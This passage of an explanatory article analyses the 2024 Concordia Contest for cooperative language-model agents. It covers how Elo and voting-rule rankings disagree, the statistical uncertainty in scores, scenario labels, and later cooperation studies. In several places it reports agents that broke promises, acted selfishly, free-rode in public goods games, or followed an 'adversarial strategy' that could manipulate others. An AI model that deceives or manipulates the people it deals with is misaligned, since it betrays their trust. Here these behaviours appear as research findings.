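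MegaMind led taehun_cgcal by only 24 points in the first stage, which by the Elo formula gave it a 53% chance of beating that agent in any one comparison. In cross-play, taehun_cgcal finished 128 points ahead, which gave it a 68% chance of beating MegaMind. Smith and colleagues caution that Elo is sensitive to noise when agents are close in rating, so noise may account for some of the reversal.

The change of partners is another plausible cause. In the first stage, entries played with background agents that the organisers had modelled on recognisable human types. An agent that picks a personality to counter each type could do well in that stage but struggle with other contestants' agents, which fit none of those types. This explanation fits MegaMind's design, but the contest did not test it.

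### Why Elo and voting rules disagree

The organisers also ranked the agents with methods from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023). These methods treat each task or game as a voter that ranks the agents from best to worst, then combine the rankings as in an election.

Lanctot and colleagues illustrate the difference from Elo with three athletes, A, B and C, who compete in five events. C finishes ahead of A in three events and ahead of B in three, while A finishes ahead of B in four. If every comparison counts as a win or a loss, A and C each have six wins out of ten, so Elo gives them the same rating. But many voting rules would make C the sole winner, because C beats both A and B in a majority of events. Elo rewards A's wide margin over B, while these rules give more weight to which opponents each athlete can beat.

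Something similar probably happened to MegaMind. Copeland's method, the simplest of the three voting rules used for cross-play, gives an agent one point for every rival it beats in a majority of votes. MegaMind received two points, for beating super_agent and the baseline, and the baseline received none. Elo still ranked MegaMind last. If all pairs met equally often, MegaMind must have won those two match-ups narrowly and lost heavily to some of the three leaders. Its place below the baseline therefore depends on the ranking method, though it finished behind the three prizewinners whichever method is used.

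The other two rules gave the same order in cross-play. Ranked pairs accepts results in order, starting with the most lopsided victories, and skips any that would contradict those already accepted. Iterative maximal lotteries finds the agent, or mixture of agents, that no other can beat on balance, removes it and repeats with the rest. This rule can reveal cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Elo would give all three the same rating if their wins were equally large.

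Adding near-copies of an agent can also distort Elo ratings. In an example from Lanctot and colleagues, agent A beats agent C 90% of the time, but with ten copies of a middling agent B added, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time. Ranked pairs and maximal lotteries avoid this problem, but Copeland's method does not.

The choice of method mattered more in the first stage, because it determined who reached the final. MegaMind came first or tied for first under all three voting rules, so its lead there did not depend on Elo. The later winner, taehun_cgcal, tied for second by Copeland's method and came fourth by maximal lotteries, but only eighth by ranked pairs. It would have missed the final if the organisers had selected five finalists by ranked pairs. It came 13th by an experimental method that counts every run as a separate vote instead of averaging the runs first. Smith and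 colleagues' own rankings contradict their remark that the winner was never in the top five at this stage.

The Cooperative AI Foundation awarded the three prizes in the order of the cross-play results, and gave honourable mentions to super_agent and MegaMind.

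## What the Concordia scores show about cooperation between language-model agents

An agent can rank first without scoring well, so Smith and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0, the lowest theoretically possible in a scenario, to 1, the highest. The average agent scored 0.426. The average was below 0.5 in most scenarios, but it was above 0.5 in several and close to 0.9 in one.

Smith and colleagues conclude that the agents have considerable room to improve. It is hard to say how much, because agents that cooperate fully may still score below 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the 2023 contest, for example, a player can earn from 0 to 5, which is rescaled to a score from 0 to 1. Two cooperators earn 3 each, for a score of 0.6, and two defectors earn 1 each, for a score of 0.2. Only a player who defects against a cooperator scores 1. If the maximum is set the same way in the Concordia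 worlds, even a group that always cooperated would score well below 1.

The average is also less certain than its standard error of 0.005 suggests. An error that small cannot include the uncertainty from sampling only 14 scenarios. If the scenarios' averages had a standard deviation of 0.2 (an invented figure), that sampling error would be 0.2/√14, or about 0.05, ten times as large.

### Fifteen entries above the baseline, or five

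In March 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation reported that 15 of the 25 entries did better than its best ready-made agent. Smith and colleagues later found that only five did significantly better. Both counts can be right, because an entry can rank above the ready-made agent by a margin too small, compared with the noise, to be statistically significant.

Fifteen of the 25 entries finished above the rational-agent baseline in the first-stage Elo ranking. The lowest of the fifteen was only three points ahead, which by the Elo formula gave it a 50.4% chance of beating the baseline in any one comparison. Even MegaMind, which ranked first, had only a 65% chance. If all 25 entries had been as good as the baseline, luck would still have put 12 or 13 above it on average, so a count of 15 is weak evidence of progress.

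For the stricter count, Smith and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the size of the scores, allowing for differences in difficulty between scenarios. The model gives a 95% range of plausible values for the difference between each entry and the baseline, and for five entries the whole range was above zero. Luck alone should produce fewer than one such case among 25 entries, so at least some of the five probably were better. Some of the other ten may have been better too, by margins too small to detect with so few scenarios. Still, most entries were either indistinguishable from the organisers' ready-made agent or significantly worse.

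### What the scenario labels can show

As in 2023, the organisers labelled each scenario with the abilities they expected it to require. This time they fixed the labels before the contest began, so the results could not influence them.

| World | Labels |
|---|---|
| Reality Show | discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, convention following |
| Pub Coordination | coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
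| Haggling | negotiation, calculation |
| Labor Collective Action | discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
| State Formation | negotiation, persuasion |

"Discouraging antisocial behaviour" means recognising uncooperative acts and punishing them appropriately. "Convention following" means adopting shared norms that emerge during play.

Smith and colleagues estimated that five of the labels each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points: persuasion, convention following, negotiation, discouraging antisocial behaviour and coordination. They argue that this is to be expected if the contest tests cooperation. The argument has some force because the organisers committed themselves in advance and because calculation, the least social of the eight abilities, is not among the five.

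But the organisers labelled whole worlds, and there are eight labels and only five worlds. Five combinations of labels are too few to determine eight separate effects, so the estimates must depend partly on the statistical model's assumptions.

The table shows that some of these estimates depend largely on one or two worlds. Reality Show and Labor Collective Action have the same labels except for convention following, so the estimated effect of that label is largely the difference in scores between these two worlds. They also differ in their rules, characters and payoffs, any of which could make one harder than the other. Coordination, hidden information and social networks apply only to Pub Coordination, so nobody could determine from the scores which of the three caused the agents trouble.

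Scenarios with the social labels may also be harder for reasons that have little to do with cooperation. For example, an elder in State Formation has to handle two negotiations, and a small language model may lose track of them. The rescaling can also affect the comparison, because cooperation may earn a smaller share of the maximum in one world than in another. A better test would compare scenarios within one world that differ in a single demand, such as two rounds of haggling in which one buyer accepts any fair price and the other needs persuading.

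### Strong and weak entries

Smith and colleagues also estimated each agent's abilities with a measurement layout, the kind of model that Tešić and colleagues applied to the 2023 entries. By its estimates, the top agents differed from the baseline mainly in persuasion, while the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. But every world except Haggling has the persuasion label, so a high estimate for persuasion may only mean that an agent did well outside Haggling. For some agents, the layout's predictions were less accurate than predicting the agent's average score every time.

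The researchers had a language model read the entries' code and transcripts to find out what went wrong during play. It judged whether each agent had followed its intended strategy and rated the agent from 1 to 5 on traits such as fairness, empathy and consistency. The most common failures were getting distracted from the task, making selfish decisions and losing sight of a goal partway through. Agents with better ratings tended to earn more.

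A language model's ratings may reflect good manners rather than cooperation, though. The model's summary of Ivy Mossheart's failed haggling described her as having "strong interpersonal skills and cooperative intent". The link between ratings and earnings is also open to doubt, because the transcripts showed how each negotiation ended, and a negotiation that ends in a deal is likely to look more cooperative.

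Contestants' responses to the survey after the contest support part of this account. They often described agents that said one thing and then did another. A worker who promises to strike and then goes to work lets the others down, and the score is the same whether the cause was selfishness or a forgotten promise.

### Other reasons for caution

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that Gemma 2 9B sometimes failed to produce meaningful output, which limits what the contest can show about cooperation. They could not afford to repeat the evaluation with other models.

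Several contestants reported that their agents had scored much higher during development than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest that these agents may have overfitted to the public scenarios, in which case the low scores don't show the limit of what language models can do. Other possible causes of the drop are the uncooperative players in some of the final scenarios and the change of evaluation model partway through the contest.

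The survey offers some clues about what makes a good entry, but only 20 teams answered it. Teams that rated their programming skills highly tended to finish better, with a correlation of −0.81 between skill and rank number (lower is better). For experience with open-source code, the correlation was −0.95. Oddly, teams that rated themselves highly at working with language models tended to finish worse, with a correlation of +0.48.

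With 20 teams and a measured correlation of 0.48, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.76. The correlation of −0.95 is suspiciously strong, because it would mean that one self-rated skill accounted for 90% of the variation in final places. It may come from fewer answers.

### When a rival's loss is a gain

Contestants also complained that Elo ratings did not always match their idea of cooperation. In a July 2026 Cooperative AI Foundation post, *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld argues that any ranking can reward players for harming one another.

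He imagines a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which players occasionally get the chance to lower their opponent's score by 100 points, without losing any points themselves and without the opponent finding out. Players who only want to maximize their own points have no reason to do this, but players who want to rank high always will, because the opponent may drop below them. They would even give up a few of their own points for the chance.

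The incentive to hurt opponents is strongest in small tournaments. With two players, one can rise in the ranking only if the other falls, but in a large field a randomly chosen opponent is unlikely to be a close rival. Oesterheld guesses that the problem is minor in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, which offer few ways to hurt an opponent at little loss to oneself, but he expects complex games to offer more.

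Organisers could remove the incentive to harm opponents by paying prizes in proportion to points, but they would then be paying people just for entering. Oesterheld proposes splitting the entrants into two groups, for example at random. Each entry plays only against members of the other group, and the organisers rank it only within its own, so harming an opponent cannot improve its place.

The split makes the results less precise, because each entry meets only about half as many opponents. Outsiders could also combine the two rankings or use the published entries to run an ordinary tournament. If the resulting unofficial ranking carried prestige, entrants would again have an incentive to harm rivals. Organisers could publish the order without the scores, but then nobody could tell whether the runner-up was nearly as good as the winner.

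Oesterheld's argument applies to the final round of the Concordia Contest, though he does not discuss the contest. The background agents in the first stage were not competing for places, so harming them did not in itself help an entrant. But in cross-play, the finalists played one another for the prizes. Splitting five finalists into two groups would leave each finalist with only two or three opponents, so the organisers would need a larger final to use Oesterheld's method.

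The designer of peace_agent, who saw the contest as zero-sum, described its approach as "an adversarial strategy". The agent could have manipulated others for its own gain, so this may not be spite in Oesterheld's sense. The published rankings have no entry named peace_agent, so they don't show whether the strategy worked.

### Newer software and newer models

In August 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation announced that Google DeepMind had released version 2.0 of Concordia. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) explains how users build both the agents and the Game Master from interchangeable components, such as a memory or a planning routine. If an agent keeps failing at negotiation, a researcher can replace only its planning component and see whether the agent improves. Tests like this could show whether caution, for instance,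 made several of the 2024 entries strong.

The contest ran on Concordia 1.8.9, which is still available along with the scenarios and the entries' code. Researchers could therefore repeat it with a stronger model, but nobody appears to have published such a test. The scores come from agents running on a 2024 model with nine billion parameters, so they don't show how well current agents cooperate.

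The closest recent evidence comes from much simpler games. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, had six language models play one another in games defined by tables of payoffs, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. When the models played a game only once, they almost always defected. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, gives the average results on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates:

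| Condition | Average result |
|---|---|
| Single game, no support for cooperation | 0.072 |
| New partners each round, with a view of their record | 0.227 or 0.321, depending on how much of the record players see |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 0.587 |
| A mediator that players can let decide for them | 0.695 |
| Contracts under which players pay one another depending on their actions | 0.801 |

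The 0.072 score is not comparable with the contest's 0.426, because two defectors score 0 on this scale but would score 0.2 in the rescaled Prisoner's Dilemma above. It also doesn't show that the models were unable to cooperate. Defecting is the rational choice in a single game, and the same models cooperated much more when they could sign contracts. The low results with new partners are more relevant to the contest, which was about cooperating with strangers.

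How often agents cooperate can depend heavily on the model. In one dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026), Gemma 3 12B, from the generation after the contest's model, cooperated almost all the time, however much of the game's history it was given. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, cooperated 99% of the time with a history length of 1 but only 25% with a history length of 80.

It is less clear whether models that reason at length before answering cooperate more. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, cite one study in which such models became free riders in public goods games and another in which they followed incentives more closely when their reputation was at stake. They suggest that better reasoning makes a model more likely to do whatever the stated payoffs reward. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) fits this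 view, since it found that reasoning models cooperated almost uniformly in a game where cooperating was in each player's own interest. If Downes and colleagues are right, a stronger model would probably do better at Haggling, where both sides lose if there is no deal. In Labor Collective Action, it might be more likely to go to work when a strike would succeed without it.
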